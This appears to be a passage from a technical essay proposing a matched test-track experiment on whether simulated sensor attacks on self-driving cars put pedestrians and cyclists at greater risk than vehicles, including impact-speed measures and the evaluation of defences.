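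The 2026 UN rules on automated driving systems (cars that drive themselves) rely on a safety case, audits, track and road tests, and monitoring once the car is in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. A manufacturer could include in it a test in which the car encounters a pedestrian during an active attack, but cybersecurity falls mainly under other rules, such as Regulation 155.

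Official assessments treat safety and security separately. Safety tests use dummies and working sensors, while security rules cover attacks but set no test of what happens to people. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when sensors reach their limits without any fault, but leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. A printed pattern that exploits a detector's limits does not fit neatly under either standard. A car could meet all of these requirements without anyone having measured whether it stops for a person while one of its sensors is under attack.

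### A matched test

Researchers could fill this gap on a test track with existing equipment. They would test whether an attack is more dangerous to a pedestrian or cyclist than to a vehicle when closing speed and direction are the same, since differences in these confounded earlier comparisons.

**Targets and speeds.** The testers use an adult pedestrian dummy, a cyclist dummy on a bicycle and a soft replica of a car, each on a low moving platform. A child dummy could follow. In every run, the car closes on the target at 35 km/h:

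| Scenario | Target's speed | Car's speed | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist or car crosses | 5 km/h | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or car moves ahead | 5 km/h | 40 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Cyclist or car moves ahead, at a realistic speed | 15 km/h | 50 km/h | 35 km/h |

All targets start in view at the same distance. In the crossing runs, the target's front edge should reach the middle of the automated car's path at the moment of impact if the automated car doesn't brake. A target car is longer than a pedestrian and blocks the path for longer, so the testers should also record how fast the automated car is moving when it reaches the crossing point. Otherwise they would count it as a braking success when a pedestrian happened to get clear.

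To simulate the attack, software in the car alters the sensor data before the driving stack receives them. The software reproduces effects that researchers have already measured, so nobody has to aim a laser at a moving car, and the testers can publish the effect without explaining how to cause it. In the equal-effort version of the test, the software removes the same width of data around each target, which shows whether people are easier to hide than other targets. In the equal-effect version, it removes each target completely from one sensor for the same time, which shows whether a hidden person is more likely to be hit than other hidden targets.

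Each run needs a matching one without the attack. The attack should always begin 3 seconds before the expected impact and end 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before it. In the crossing runs, with the usual delay and braking, the car should stop in time if the attack ends at 1.5 seconds, hit the target at about 22 km/h if it ends at 1 second, and hit it at about 35 km/h if it ends at 0.5 seconds. If the impact speed is higher than expected, the tracker or fusion software has probably added its own delay. If it is lower, another sensor has probably compensated.

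The driving stack controls the car throughout the test, and the testers record any contact, the impact speed and the smallest gap. FMVSS 127 requires only a pass or a fail, but impact speed matters because a car that hits someone at 10 km/h is much less dangerous than one that hits them at 35 km/h. ISO's *Test method to evaluate the performance of autonomous emergency braking systems* (2023), a draft standard for braking tests with pedestrian dummies, covers how to determine impact speed.

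Testing the three targets at 5 km/h in two directions, with and without one version of the attack, gives 12 conditions. At the 80 runs per condition suggested earlier, that makes 960 runs, or 80 hours on the track if each run takes five minutes. The testers could first use a simulator to choose the most informative attack durations, then repeat the most dangerous conditions in the dark.

**Defences and false alarms.** The testers then repeat the runs with each defence switched on. They also drive the car in ordinary traffic without an attack, with a safety driver on board, and count how often it brakes needlessly per 1,000 kilometres. For each hard stop, they can use the recorded deceleration to calculate whether a cyclist riding 5 metres behind would have hit the car. A defence should get credit only if it lowers impact speeds for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for vehicles, and does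 not make the car fail to detect more people when there is no attack.
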